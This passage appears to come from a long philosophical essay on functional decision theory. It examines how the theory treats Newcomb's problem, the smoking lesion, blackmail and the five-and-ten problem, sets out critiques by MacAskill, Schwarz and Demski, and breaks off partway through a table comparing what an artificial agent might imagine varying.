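F is the output of the function that the agent's decision process computes, given her beliefs and what she has observed. The expression do(F = A) stands for an intervention that sets this output to A. The agent changes whatever depends on the output in her graph and leaves everything else unchanged. Causal decision theory can use the same formula with the physical act in place of F. *Cheating Death in Damascus* sums up the difference as intervening "on your algorithm, not on your action."

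All three theories recommend the same choice whenever an act is correlated only with what it causes, as in deciding whether to take an umbrella.

### The rule at work

For Newcomb's problem, a functional decision theorist draws this graph:

choice ← output of the function → prediction → contents of the opaque box

She first imagines setting the output to "one box". In that case she takes one box, and a predictor who is right 99% of the time has probably filled it. She then imagines setting the output to "two boxes", in which case the box is probably empty.

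The formula gives $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so she takes one box. Both figures match EDT's, but she got them by following arrows from the function's output, not by asking what her choice would be evidence for.

The graph has the same shape as the earlier one, with the function's output in place of the disposition. A causal decision theorist cuts the arrow into the choice, whereas a functional decision theorist intervenes one step further back, on the function's output. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a version of the theory in which she instead imagines having a different disposition or using a different function to make decisions. They argue that she would gain nothing by this, because the predictor studied the function she actually uses. She would still have to suppose that the predictor had forecast her behaviour as though her actual function gave different results.

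Their version of the twin prisoner's dilemma pays dollars for cooperating or defecting, in place of years in prison for staying silent or confessing:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the twins are certain to reason alike, an agent who follows FDT reasons that setting the output to "cooperate" makes both cooperate, which gives her $1,000,000, while setting it to "defect" makes both defect, which gives her $1,000. She therefore cooperates. A causal decision theorist sets only her own act, and she defects because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000.

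The agent doesn't have to be certain that her partner reasons as she does. Let q be her probability that they compute the same function. If they don't, suppose the partner cooperates with probability r, whatever the agent's function yields. A defector always gets $1,000, plus a million if the partner cooperates, so:

W(cooperate) = [q + (1 − q)r] × $1,000,000

W(defect) = (1 − q)r × $1,000,000 + $1,000

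Cooperating is better by q × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so the agent should cooperate if q is more than one in a thousand. The value of r makes no difference. An evidential decision theorist would also count any correlation that remained when the functions differed, for example because the two prisoners had the same upbringing.

FDT differs from both of the older theories, CDT and EDT, when the agent can see the money. In a variant of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent. The predictor put in the million if it forecast that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, would leave the thousand behind. She sees that both boxes are full. CDT and EDT recommend taking both, since the million is already in front of her, while FDT recommends leaving the thousand.

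This happens because FDT treats an observation as an input to the function. The agent asks what would follow if her function returned "leave the thousand" when she sees two full boxes. Suppose again that the predictor is right 99% of the time, and that she takes both boxes if she finds the second one empty. The expected payoff of leaving the thousand is then 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. The expected payoff of taking it is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

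To evaluate taking the thousand, she supposes that the other box is 99% likely to be empty, although she can see that it is full. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the recommendation may seem strange, but reply that people who follow it will almost always find a million, while people who don't will almost always find an empty box. A causal decision theorist can agree that people who follow it end up richer and still see no reason to leave $1,000 behind once the million is in view. In the ordinary version of the problem, people can also disagree about whether an agent who doesn't know what is in the box should use her choice as evidence about it. Here she can see what is in the box, so the disagreement is only about whether logical dependence should count.

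### Would a shared factory explain the match?

Two ordinary calculators have a common cause, perhaps the factory that built them both, and Reichenbach's principle is to look for such a cause behind a correlation. Yudkowsky includes the factory in his graph, with arrows to the initial states of both machines, but he doesn't think it can replace the node for the answer. The observer has already inspected both machines, so learning where they came from would tell her nothing more about what they will display. If the factory were the only link in the graph, the two displays would be independent once she knew the machines' states. The factory explains why both machines multiply correctly, but a graph with only that link doesn't predict the match she expects between their displays.

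Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that two systems' outputs can match without a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth share much of their causal history, but suppose explorers found two calculators on different sides of the universe, one built by humans and one by aliens, and both gave 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048. The explorers might conclude that the two species had discovered arithmetic independently. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people might explain the convergence by citing universals, laws of nature, or mathematical structures, and that the relationship isn't necessarily causal. Two species could similarly converge on the same theory of rational choice.

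The example is a good one, though physical causes still explain much of it. Each species presumably wanted correct sums and threw away machines that got them wrong. Each machine therefore has its own physical history, which explains why it shows 7,336. As with Lange's two pendulums, citing both histories makes the match look like a coincidence, whereas the fact that 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,336 explains both results. The underpinning claim still holds, provided that two separate processes can together establish a dependence.

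The example has less bearing on Newcomb's problem, where the predictor studied the agent, so the choice and the prediction have a common cause. A causal decision theorist who takes both boxes will also defect against an alien who reasons exactly as she does. She can grant that their choices match for a mathematical reason and still defect, on the grounds that her choice does not affect the alien's.

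Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they are agnostic about what computations and other logical objects are. To keep the exposition simple, they describe both agents as depending on the same function, but they note that one could instead say the agents depend on each other. This caution is sensible, since a theory of choice shouldn't have to wait for philosophers to settle whether numbers exist. But it means that they have to defend their rule by the quality of its advice, rather than by saying that the agent literally controls an abstract object.

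### Is the node only a record of ignorance?

A more serious objection is that the extra node seems to describe what the observer hasn't worked out, rather than a relation between the machines. Someone who could finish any computation instantly would look at the transistors on Mars and know that the display will show 56,088. She would know the same about Venus, so she would learn nothing from seeing either display. In Nadia's case, she would already know the digit and would always be 99% confident in each machine. There would be no correlation left to explain.

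Yudkowsky concedes most of this. He writes that a reasoner who knew every logical consequence of her beliefs would never be uncertain about a calculation, and he treats the node as a way to account for real reasoners, who don't know all those consequences.

He also thinks ordinary probabilities reflect ignorance. If a churning barrel contains 30 red balls and 10 white ones, people say the next ball has a 75% chance of being red, but a good enough computer model of the barrel might predict its colour with certainty. Similarly, someone who knew the state of every bacterium in the theatre company's restaurant could predict which actors would fall ill, and would learn nothing about the leading man from seeing the leading lady ill in bed. The tainted food would still be a common cause of their illnesses. So a correlation can reflect a relation in the world even if it vanishes for someone with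 complete information.

That is a fair answer as far as it goes, but a cook can throw away bad food so that fewer actors fall ill, whereas nobody can change the product of 123 and 456. Typing different numbers into both calculators makes them run a different computation and leaves the answer to the old one unchanged. The similarities Yudkowsky describes between the node and a cause, such as inference and screening off, all concern what a person should believe. FDT also needs the node to resemble a cause when an agent asks what would happen if the node's value were different.

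Even with complete knowledge of the physical facts, the ideal reasoner would know that the displays would agree if anybody typed the same two numbers into both machines. This relation depends on how people built the machines, not on anyone's ignorance. The objection is therefore right about the correlation between the displays but wrong about the shared function. However, we can't infer from the machines' agreement on every input what would follow if they gave a different answer to this input.

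### Deliberating without knowing the answer

The main reply is that an agent who is still deciding is never in the ideal reasoner's position. Nadia could calculate the digit before placing a bet, but she can't calculate her own decision before making it, because working out what she will decide is the same process as deciding. According to Yudkowsky, an agent with a deterministic decision process has to imagine it producing several outputs, although all but one are logically impossible, and she learns which one is possible only by finishing the process.

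He claims that timeless decision theorists may still imagine impossible situations, but only ones they don't yet know to be impossible, whereas causal decision theorists imagine ones they could already recognise as impossible. For example, if Andy reasons that the copy has already taken both boxes and asks what he would get by taking one, he is imagining that the same computation gave different results at 7 a.m. and 8 a.m. Even an agent who can guess what she will do doesn't know it as a matter of logic, as long as further thought might change her mind.

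A causal decision theorist can avoid imagining a contradiction, however, by supposing that Andy's computer suffers a fault just before he acts, so that he takes one box although the copy took two. Such a fault is logically possible and resembles one of Lewis's small miracles. Yudkowsky allows her a similar test, in which an outside force that the predictor didn't foresee presses the button. A functional decision theorist can object that Andy wants to know where his reasoning should lead, not what would happen if his hardware failed, and that an act produced by a fault wouldn't be the conclusion of that reasoning. This is probably the best argument for intervening on the function rather than the act, but it concerns which question a deliberator should ask, and a two-boxer may still think the important one is what the act would bring about.

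Not knowing one's own decision also causes a practical difficulty for causal decision theorists. In a case of Yudkowsky's, the predictor has filled the opaque box in 63 of 100 earlier games, and a causal decision theorist is undecided. A third button takes both boxes and also stakes $100 on a bet that returns $500 if the opaque box is full. If he goes by the past games, the bet seems to be worth 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215. But the predictor will have foreseen that he would take both boxes, so the opaque box is almost certainly empty and he will lose his stake. He can avoid the mistake by anticipating his choice, as agents do in Skyrms's theory of deliberation. He then has to use the match between choice and prediction to estimate what is in the box, but ignore it when he compares taking one box with taking two. This is consistent, but he needs a reason for ignoring the match in the comparison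 that doesn't also undermine using it in the estimate.

The reply about deliberation doesn't establish the parity claim either. In the smoking lesion problem, an agent who hasn't decided whether to smoke is just as ignorant of her own choice, and learning it would give her evidence about her gene. Under FDT, she should disregard that evidence and smoke. So uncertainty about one's decision can't be what makes a correlation a ground for choice.

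An agent may not even need to be uncertain about its own choice. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent called Fiona who follows FDT and knows herself well enough to be almost sure that she will take one box. She still values taking both at $11,000, because her formula sets the output to "two boxes" however unlikely she thinks it is. To do this correctly, she needs an account of what would follow from an output that, mathematically, her function doesn't have. They acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory theory of such suppositions, known as counterpossibles, and call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They regard the problem as technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if infinitely many pairs of primes differed by two (the twin prime conjecture) and what would follow if they didn't, although one of the two is presumably impossible. But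 mathematicians don't know which one is impossible, while Fiona is nearly certain which of her options is.

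## How can a dependence that should guide choice be told from a misleading correlation?

A functional decision theorist takes one box in Newcomb's problem but smokes in the smoking lesion problem, so she needs a way to tell the two correlations apart. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version of the lesion problem that makes them look as similar as possible. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of its carriers a fatal cancer, which only 1% of other people get. Smoking itself is harmless. It is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of the cancer is worth $1,000,000, so the payoffs are exactly those of Newcomb's problem:

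| | No cancer, or box full | Cancer, or box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain, or take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Smoke, or take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In both problems, the agent's act has no influence on whether she gets the million, and she can have an extra thousand for certain. Gibbard and Harper concluded that nobody can consistently take one box and also smoke.

Yudkowsky answered that even a causal decision theorist would treat the two problems differently if she could make binding commitments. Before the predictor examined her, she would gladly commit to taking one box, because that would raise her chance of a full box from 1% to 99%. But she would refuse to commit to not smoking, because that would cost her $1,000 without lowering her chance of cancer.

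A causal decision theorist can reply that the commitment works only because it comes before the prediction, whereas the choice comes after it. But the contrast does bring out a difference between the causal graphs:

prediction ← way of deciding → choice

cancer ← lesion → love of smoking → choice

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's way of deciding gives rise to both her choice and the prediction. In the lesion problem, the common cause is the lesion, which comes before her way of deciding, and the cancer would have been just as likely if she had decided in some other way.

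### The tickle defence

Evidential decision theorists can deny that their theory gives bad advice about the lesion. Ellery Eells argued that a common cause can influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires, and that she knows what these are. This is called the tickle defence because a carrier would notice the lesion's effect as a "tickle", an urge to smoke.

Suppose half of a population has the lesion, and 95% of carriers and 5% of everyone else crave cigarettes. Whether or not they have the lesion, 90% of people with the craving smoke, and 10% of people without it do. Someone who couldn't tell whether she had the craving would have an 85% chance of cancer if she smoked and a 15% chance if she didn't, so the evidential formula would give $148,200 for smoking and $852,800 for refraining. But someone who feels the craving has a 94.1% chance of cancer either way. For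 her, the formula gives $60,000 for smoking and $59,000 for refraining, so she smokes.

The calculation changes if the lesion also affects people in ways they don't notice. Suppose that among people with the craving, 90% of carriers smoke but only 80% of non-carriers do. Smoking is then slight evidence of the lesion even for someone who knows she has the craving, and the calculation favors refraining by about $48,500.

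Eells had assumed that a common cause screens off its effects from each other. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober (1986) defended the evidential theory without this assumption. They argued that the theory depends on assumptions about rational deliberation, not about the nature of causation. Their defence is therefore less vulnerable to cases like Cartwright's chemical factory, where the effects of a common cause remain correlated even given that cause, but it is less help to people who are often unsure why they do things.

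The correlation with the prediction also disappears if the predictor bases the prediction on an inclination that the agent can feel. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a version of EDT with the tickle defence recommends smoking and taking both boxes, as CDT does, but doesn't distinguish the predictor from the lesion.

The correlation is harder to screen off when the predictor simulates the agent's whole deliberation. Like Andy with the record of his own state, the agent can know how she started out without knowing where her thinking will end, so her choice remains evidence about the money until she knows her conclusion. EDT can then recommend both smoking and taking one box, but this different treatment of the two cases depends on how well she knows herself. If she could foresee her conclusion, she would take both boxes, even though the predictor would have done nothing differently.

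### Would the correlation survive the agent's decision?

In the LessWrong thread that produced the parity claim, a participant suggested that an agent should use everything she knows about how events depend on each other, except for dependences that her own decision would break. On this view, EDT wrongly relies on correlations that the decision would break, and CDT wrongly ignores some that would survive the decision.

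One way to apply the suggestion is to ask what would happen if everyone reasoned as the agent does. If half the population has the lesion and everyone decides to smoke, half still get cancer, and people average $501,000. If everyone decides to refrain, half still get cancer, and they average $500,000, so smoking is no longer evidence of cancer. But if everyone facing a 99% reliable predictor makes the same choice, the predictions still match the choices, so people do far better if they all take one box.

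The participant made a similar argument about a predictor that is right 90% of the time and relies on psychological tests people took as children. Someone else in the thread thought the agent should take both boxes, since the tests were long over. The participant answered that the predictor wouldn't be right 90% of the time if people could beat it by thinking this way. The other person replied that it could be, as long as only 10% of people thought that way. That reply seems correct, because a predictor's record with other people doesn't show that it can predict someone who reasons differently from them. The agent therefore needs some reason to think it would have foreseen her reasoning in particular.

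The word "survive" also needs qualifying. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, coin tosses removed the correlation between choice and prediction, and they would also remove the correlation between choice and lesion. The suggestion therefore separates the two cases only if the agent decides by her usual reasoning, which the predictor has studied. A causal decision theorist will add that the agent is choosing only for herself, and that taking one box doesn't make everyone else do so.

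### Would it survive a change of program?

Another LessWrong writer proposed imagining that one could choose the agent's source code. On this proposal, a prediction depends on the agent in the relevant sense to the extent that it relies on correlations that would hold whatever code was chosen.

Suppose an engineer is programming a robot that will face both the smoking lesion problem and Newcomb's problem. If she programs it to smoke whatever its physical condition, its smoking will be no evidence of a lesion, and a lesion will be as likely as before. In Newcomb's problem, though, a predictor studies the code, so its forecast will match the robot's choice whichever program she writes. She should therefore write a program that smokes and takes one box.

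This test also covers some predictors that never look at the code. Suppose the predictor forecasts one box if the robot took one box in more than half of 100 earlier games. The robot's program also produced those choices, so the engineer has a reason to make it take one box. The writer thought that Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of subjunctive dependence would exclude this case. A reply on the same forum argued that the definition includes it, because the robot used the same decision procedure in the earlier games. The reply added that such a predictor is easy to exploit, since a robot that took one box just over half the time would find the million in every later game and average nearly $1,000,500.

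The engineer could do even better with a program that took one box in the first 100 games and both in the next. So this correlation holds under some changes to the code but not others, and the test needs a rule about which changes to consider.

A two-boxer has a more basic reply. The engineer's choice of code causes the later prediction, so a causal decision theorist in her position would write the same program. But by the time the robot sees the boxes, its code and the prediction are both settled, so which act is best now is a separate question from which program was best to write.

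### Does the other system work out the decision?

Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether the system correlated with an agent's choice evaluates her decision. A predictor builds an accurate model of her and reasons about what she will choose, so it contains something like a twin of her. Because a lesion doesn't evaluate her decision, a functional decision theorist gives cancer the same probability whether she imagines smoking or refraining. She can therefore conclude that smoking is better by $1,000 without first noticing a craving.

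In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) objects that most predictors wouldn't pass this test. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. Or it might paint the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour and that she will struggle to leave the box behind. Neither method resembles running her decision process, so FDT would treat the correlation as it treats the lesion and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the theory's appeal, because people who favour taking one box don't usually ask how the predictor makes its predictions.

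The Scottish example is less damaging than it looks. Suppose the predictor fills the box for every Scot and for nobody English. A Scot who knows this can count on the million and should take the extra thousand too, while an English person who takes only one box gets nothing. Even EDT recommends taking both boxes here, because once the agent knows her nationality and the predictor's method, her choice is no evidence about whether the box is full.

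If the agent also knows about any craving she has, the tests give this advice:

| Test | Lesion | Predictor that simulates her | Predictor that goes by nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT with the tickle defence | Smoke | One box, unless she already knows her conclusion | Both boxes |
| Would the correlation hold if everyone reasoned as she does? | Smoke | One box | Both boxes |
| Would it hold whatever program she ran? | Smoke | One box | Both boxes |
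| Does the other system compute or model her decision function? | Smoke | One box | Both boxes |

MacAskill's objection has more force when the agent doesn't know how the predictor makes its predictions. EDT then recommends one box because of the predictor's record, whereas FDT's recommendation depends on how likely she thinks it is that the predictor models her. As with the twin who may not reason as she does, a small probability is enough. If the model would be 99% accurate, and the contents otherwise don't depend on her decision function, FDT recommends one box as long as that probability is more than about one in a thousand. FDT would therefore recommend both boxes in far fewer cases than MacAskill suggests, at least when the prize is this large. If the opaque box could hold only $10,000, the probability would have to be more than about 10%.

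Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, agrees that FDT may recommend both boxes more often than it should, but doubts that one box is right against very crude predictors. He adds that the agent's decision might be weakly linked even to a forecast about Scots in general. If 10% of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that helps to explain her choice, supposing that she chose differently might mean supposing that they did too, though that change might still be too small to alter the forecast.

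### Small differences and ambiguous calculators

MacAskill also argues that no sharp line separates a predictor from a lesion. In one case, a physical process inclines people to take one box and also puts money in it. FDT recommends taking both boxes, as with the lesion. In a second case, the process works through another person, who examines it, sees that it will make the agent take one box, and puts in the money. FDT presumably recommends taking one box. MacAskill asks why the extra person should matter so much, and what to do if this person only half understands the process. Somewhere in a series of such cases, a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's recommendation.

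Several people replied that decisions often change suddenly. If one hotel's price rises a penny at a time, at some point a traveller will switch to another. At that point, the two hotels are almost equally good, so choosing the worse one would matter very little. However, if computing the agent's decision function is all or nothing, a tiny change could turn a $1,000 advantage for two boxes into a $979,000 advantage for one. To avoid this, a functional decision theorist has to let dependence come in degrees.

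A better reply, also in the comments, is that adding an observer needn't matter, because the process still comes before the agent's decision and her decision doesn't determine what it is like. If the observer follows a rule, such as paying everyone whose scan has a certain pattern, the money depends on the pattern and FDT recommends taking both boxes. If the observer works through how someone with that pattern would reason about the boxes, the money depends on the result of that reasoning. This is the same distinction as in the causal graphs of the predictor and the lesion, though it doesn't settle the case of the person who half understands.

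MacAskill's deepest objection to functional decision theory is that there may be no fact about what a physical system computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it displays a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one wouldn't. The two calculators run the same algorithm if people in that country use the sign to mean "positive", but different algorithms if they use it to mean "negative". MacAskill thinks that only the physical processes are really there, and that the rest is interpretation. Whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm, and therefore what functional decision theory advises, would then also be a matter of interpretation.

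In this example, one need not decide whether the algorithms are the same. When an ordinary calculator displays 5, the foreign one displays −5 for the same sum. If an agent's simulated twin thinks in French, her "deux boîtes" matches the agent's "two boxes". The agent needs to know which of its outputs matches which of the twin's, and either reading of the minus sign gives the same pairs.

MacAskill anticipates the harder problem that one can find almost any algorithm almost anywhere, given enough freedom in matching physical states to steps of a computation. Part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's decision process, and supposing a different decision would then mean supposing a different economy. Demski agrees that a good theory of computation mustn't have this result, and calls the problem one of the main obstacles to a satisfactory account. He thinks people need such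 a theory anyway, for example to say which systems can suffer.

A natural restriction requires the match to hold for other inputs as well. A simulation of the agent would have tracked her reasoning if the prizes had been different, whereas a match with the economy that somebody found afterwards would almost certainly fail. This rules out the silliest cases, but it doesn't determine how similar two imperfectly matched people must be. A LessWrong commenter similarly complained that a physical system's behaviour determines which function describes it, not the other way round. Engineers build a calculator to compute a chosen function, but nobody built human beings to a specification, so we can't consult a design to find out which function a person computes.

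### Bombs, blackmail and fathers

A dependence could pass FDT's test and still seem a bad ground for choice. In MacAskill's best-known example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and Right is empty but costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated her, and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, left a note saying that the simulation took Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left despite the bomb, because if the agent's decision function yielded "Left", the simulation would have taken Left too and there would be no bomb.

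MacAskill holds that an agent who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best outcome. Demski replies that we should judge a strategy by the probabilities that define the problem. People whose strategy is to take Left almost never see a bomb, and they save $100. By that standard, Left is the better strategy for anyone who values her life at less than $100 trillion trillion. Demski compares the person facing the bomb to a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost. The comparison is inexact because a gambler can't take back a bet after seeing the result, while the agent can still take Right.

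Another commenter asked what the simulated agent saw. If she saw no bomb, a bomb in Left means the predictor made a mistake, and the agent can follow the strategy of taking Left unless it contains a bomb. The conflict remains only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

Others pointed out that MacAskill's principle also gives bad results in one of Derek Parfit's cases. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if he believes she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive. He detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, she can only lose by paying, so CDT and EDT recommend not paying. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, someone who would pay can expect to lose $10,990, and someone who wouldn't can expect to lose $990,000. MacAskill can say that this shows what sort of person to be, not which act is best. He favours a form of CDT that evaluates acts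 and characters separately, so keeping the money could be the right act even for someone who would have done better to be an honest person.

Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal that rejected it, explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) why he finds FDT's advice "insane". Suppose a blackmailer will ruin an agent unless she pays $1, and she is sure that nothing like this will happen again. FDT recommends refusing, because the blackmailer was good at predicting who would pay and tended to leave alone those who wouldn't. Schwarz answers that the agent can't choose not to be a target, because she already is one. He adds that if an agent were proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, CDT would also recommend refusing, so one can build agents who resist blackmail without FDT.

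His most revealing case is that of a man deciding whether to have children. The man knows that children would make his life miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He thinks his father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose existing happily is worth 100, existing miserably 60 and not existing 0, and let q be the probability that his father computed the same function. On FDT, having children is worth 60 and not having them is worth 100 × (1 − q), so he should have children if q is more than 0.4. A causal decision theorist in his place has no children and gets 100.

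A commenter objected that the story is impossible because it seems to require an endless line of ancestors who all made the same choice. Schwarz replied that he meant the son would probably, not certainly, choose as his father did. On that reading the example works, and the father passes FDT's test better than most predictors would, because he computed the same function as his son. A functional decision theorist can accept FDT's advice and say that the son owes his existence to the same reasoning, though few people would find that comforting. If the son should instead ignore what his father did, sharing a decision function isn't enough to make a dependence a ground for choice.

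Comparing who ends up better off hasn't resolved the matter. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. A reply calls such cases unfair, since one can invent a similar punishment for followers of any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise distinguish rewarding people for what they choose from rewarding them for how they choose it. Schwarz objects that a causal decision theorist could also call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the result depends on the contents of a box, which the agent can't influence. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes the debate as an impasse.

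### Five dollars or ten

Even if everyone agreed which systems compute the agent's decision function, FDT would still need an account of what would follow if the function gave an output that it doesn't in fact give. This problem arises even without a predictor. For example, an agent that is a program and knows its own code can take either $5 or $10 from a table. It searches for a proof of what it will get from each act, stops at the first such proof it finds, and does the act with the better result. It should take $10.

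In elementary logic, an "if ... then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. If the agent had proved that it would take $5, it could therefore prove "if I take $10, I get nothing". It could also prove "if I take $10, I get a million". But if it found the proof that it gets nothing first, it would seem to have an excellent reason to take $5.

One might expect the agent to avoid this by not proving anything about its own choice in advance. That isn't enough. Let L be the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get nothing". The argument then runs as follows:

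1. If the agent finds a proof of L, it takes $5, because $5 is better than nothing.
2. If it takes $5, L is true. The first half is obvious, and the second half is true because its "if" part is false.
3. So the agent can prove that if L is provable, L is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any statement for which one can prove this is itself provable.
5. So there is a proof of L, and if the agent finds it first, it takes $5.

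The details depend on the order in which the agent searches, but the agent makes no logical mistake, and L is true because the agent never takes the $10. Researchers call this the five-and-ten problem. A causal decision theorist avoids it by asking what would happen if something moved the agent's hand to the $10. The agent would then get $10.

Schwarz makes the same point against FDT. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions, and conclude that there isn't one. If we reasoned the same way from a false supposition about FDT's output, we would have to accept that if FDT recommended taking two boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square. MacAskill worries that a world with different arithmetic would have no atoms. Baron and colleagues faced a similar problem when they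 had to keep a change in arithmetic from eliminating the cicadas.

Schwarz also worries that an agent who supposes a false output would have probabilities that break the ordinary rules, since she presumably stays certain of the basic arithmetic that implies the output is false. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore can't simply take over the mathematical foundations that James Joyce gave CDT. Another of Schwarz's worries arises because a function has outputs for many inputs. If FDT in fact gives one answer to Newcomb's problem and another to blackmail, it isn't clear whether an agent who supposes a different answer to Newcomb's problem should also suppose a different answer to blackmail. If she should, she might take one box because of what would happen in a blackmail case.

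He suggests an easier supposition, "I am the kind of agent who takes one box". This could have been true, and the predictor would then have studied a different kind of agent and filled the box. With the lesion held fixed, the same method recommends smoking, so it separates the two cases without supposing anything mathematically impossible. It is less useful to someone whose exact copy is on the far side of the universe, because the copy might have stayed the same even if she had been a different kind of agent.

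### Attempts at repair

Demski admits that the problem of logical suppositions looks fatal if some other theory can avoid it. He first argued that none can, because physics is mathematics and any supposition about the physical world is therefore a mathematical one. Another commenter replied that a sudden change in a physical system's state can be described quite precisely without changing any mathematics, and Demski dropped the argument. He still thinks EDT has trouble with agents who can prove what they will do.

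He mentions two partial repairs. The first is logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It partly answers the worry about incoherent probabilities, but so far it has produced something closer to EDT's conditional probabilities than to the suppositions FDT needs. The second is a simplified model in which the agent uses provability logic to work out, from what it can prove, which acts are possible. A deterministic agent then has several options to compare even though it will take only one.

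*Operationalizing FDT*, a forum post that was online by March 2026, instead tries to define an intervention on a logical fact. With an ordinary intervention, nobody has to worry about observations of the act's effects, because those effects are still in the future. In a logical graph they may not be. Parfit's hitchhiker is already in the city, and her being there depends on whether her decision process yields "pay". If she holds on to the fact that she is there, paying just costs her money. So the post proposes that she forget, for the purposes of the calculation, whatever depends on the output. That leaves two ways to get her to pay:

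| | Keep observations that depend on the output | Forget them |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the arrows into the output | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| Leave the arrows in place | Doesn't pay (this is EDT) | Pays |

The two versions that pay give different advice to someone who has proved that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both, although burning the money has no influence on her death. She burns the money if she leaves the arrows in place and keeps it if she cuts them. In the simplest graph of the smoking lesion problem, which has an arrow from the lesion into the agent's decision process, the agent smokes if she cuts the arrow and refrains if she leaves it. The post doesn't settle which version is right, and it leaves the smoking lesion problem open, calling it "extremely confusing".

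An operation of this kind could solve the five-and-ten problem. The agent would set its output to "take $10" and follow the arrows to a gain of $10, without deriving anything from a contradiction. But the agent needs the right arrows, and it has to forget a logical fact without forgetting how that fact is connected to others. The post suggests going back to the probabilities the agent had before it knew the facts, and drawing arrows that fit the patterns of independence in those probabilities. Another suggestion is to count two facts as dependent if a joint proof of both is shorter than their separate proofs combined. A commenter objected that this leaves out facts that make each other less likely, since having one proof never makes it harder to find another.

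In practice, the method in *Operationalizing FDT* starts with an intuitive guess at the graph and then checks it against those patterns. Several graphs can fit the same probabilities but imply different results for an intervention, though the post expresses hope that richer sets of facts will rule most of them out. Until they do, someone who already thinks that predictions depend on the agent's decision function and lesions don't will draw the arrows accordingly, and will calculate that she should take one box and smoke.

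## Can the physical causal story alone justify taking one box?

An agent that could reach FDT's recommended choices by reasoning only about ordinary causes wouldn't need to work out what follows from an impossible output. The LessWrong participant who doubted logical causation hoped for something like this, and thought a causal decision theorist that could rewrite its own decision-making would handle most Newcomb-like problems.

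### Binding oneself in advance

As Yudkowsky pointed out, a causal decision theorist would gladly commit to taking one box before the predictor examined her. She could sign a contract to pay a $2,000 penalty if she takes both boxes. When she later faces them, taking the transparent box would gain her $1,000 but cost her $2,000, so by the causal formula she should leave it. The predictor sees the contract and puts the million in the opaque box. A program could get the same result by rewriting its code to take one box.

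Simon Burgess, in *Newcomb's Problem and Its Conditional Evidence* (2012), divides the problem into a stage before the predictor has finished gathering information and a stage after. In the first stage, people can still influence the prediction, and Burgess thinks they should commit to taking one box. But he thinks anyone who reaches the second stage uncommitted should take both. Eric Barnes reached a similar view in *Rationality, Dispositions, and the Newcomb Paradox* (1997). He concluded that taking both boxes is the rational act, but that rational agents will usually take one because they will have had good reason to acquire the disposition to do so.

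If the agent has enough warning and some way to bind herself, she ends up doing what FDT recommends. But her reasoning justifies signing the contract, not leaving $1,000 behind. The penalty changes the payoffs, so she no longer faces the original problem when she chooses. If she could cancel the contract for less than $1,000 once the predictor had left, CDT would recommend canceling it. Barnes's disposition has no penalty attached, so it has to be strong enough to make her do something she would consider irrational if she stopped to think.

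The plan also fails for predictions that already exist. Suppose a program that follows CDT first learns of Newcomb's problem at noon. One predictor scanned it at 11 a.m. and another will scan it at 1 p.m., and each is right 99% of the time. A rewrite at noon can influence only the later prediction, so the program turns itself into one that takes one box from the 1 p.m. predictor and both boxes from the 11 a.m. predictor. Its expected payoff is $990,000 from the later game and $11,000 from the earlier one. Even if the 11 a.m. predictor had foreseen the rewrite, it would also have foreseen that the new program would take both boxes, and would have left the opaque one empty.

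Some decision theorists call the rewritten program "Son of CDT", because it still ignores any correlation that existed before the rewrite. A program that follows FDT takes one box from both predictors, as long as each modelled the decision function the program now uses. If the 11 a.m. predictor had studied only the old code and ignored what the program might become, FDT would also recommend taking both of that predictor's boxes.

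### Moving the choice back to the disposition

Another approach includes only physical causes in the causal graph but changes which variable the agent imagines setting. In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012), Wolfgang Spohn argued that causal decision theorists should take one box. In his graph, the agent's decision state causes both the prediction and the act.

Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory*, set out a similar proposal for artificial agents. She asked what such an agent should vary when it works out what would happen if it acted differently, and compared three answers. It could vary its physical act, its "innards", meaning the circuitry between its inputs and its acts, or the output of the algorithm it runs. Each choice leads to different behaviour:

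| What the agent imagines setting | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma with a similar agent that it can't influence |
|---|---|---|
| Its act | Takes both boxes | Defects |
| Its innards | Takes one box | Defects |
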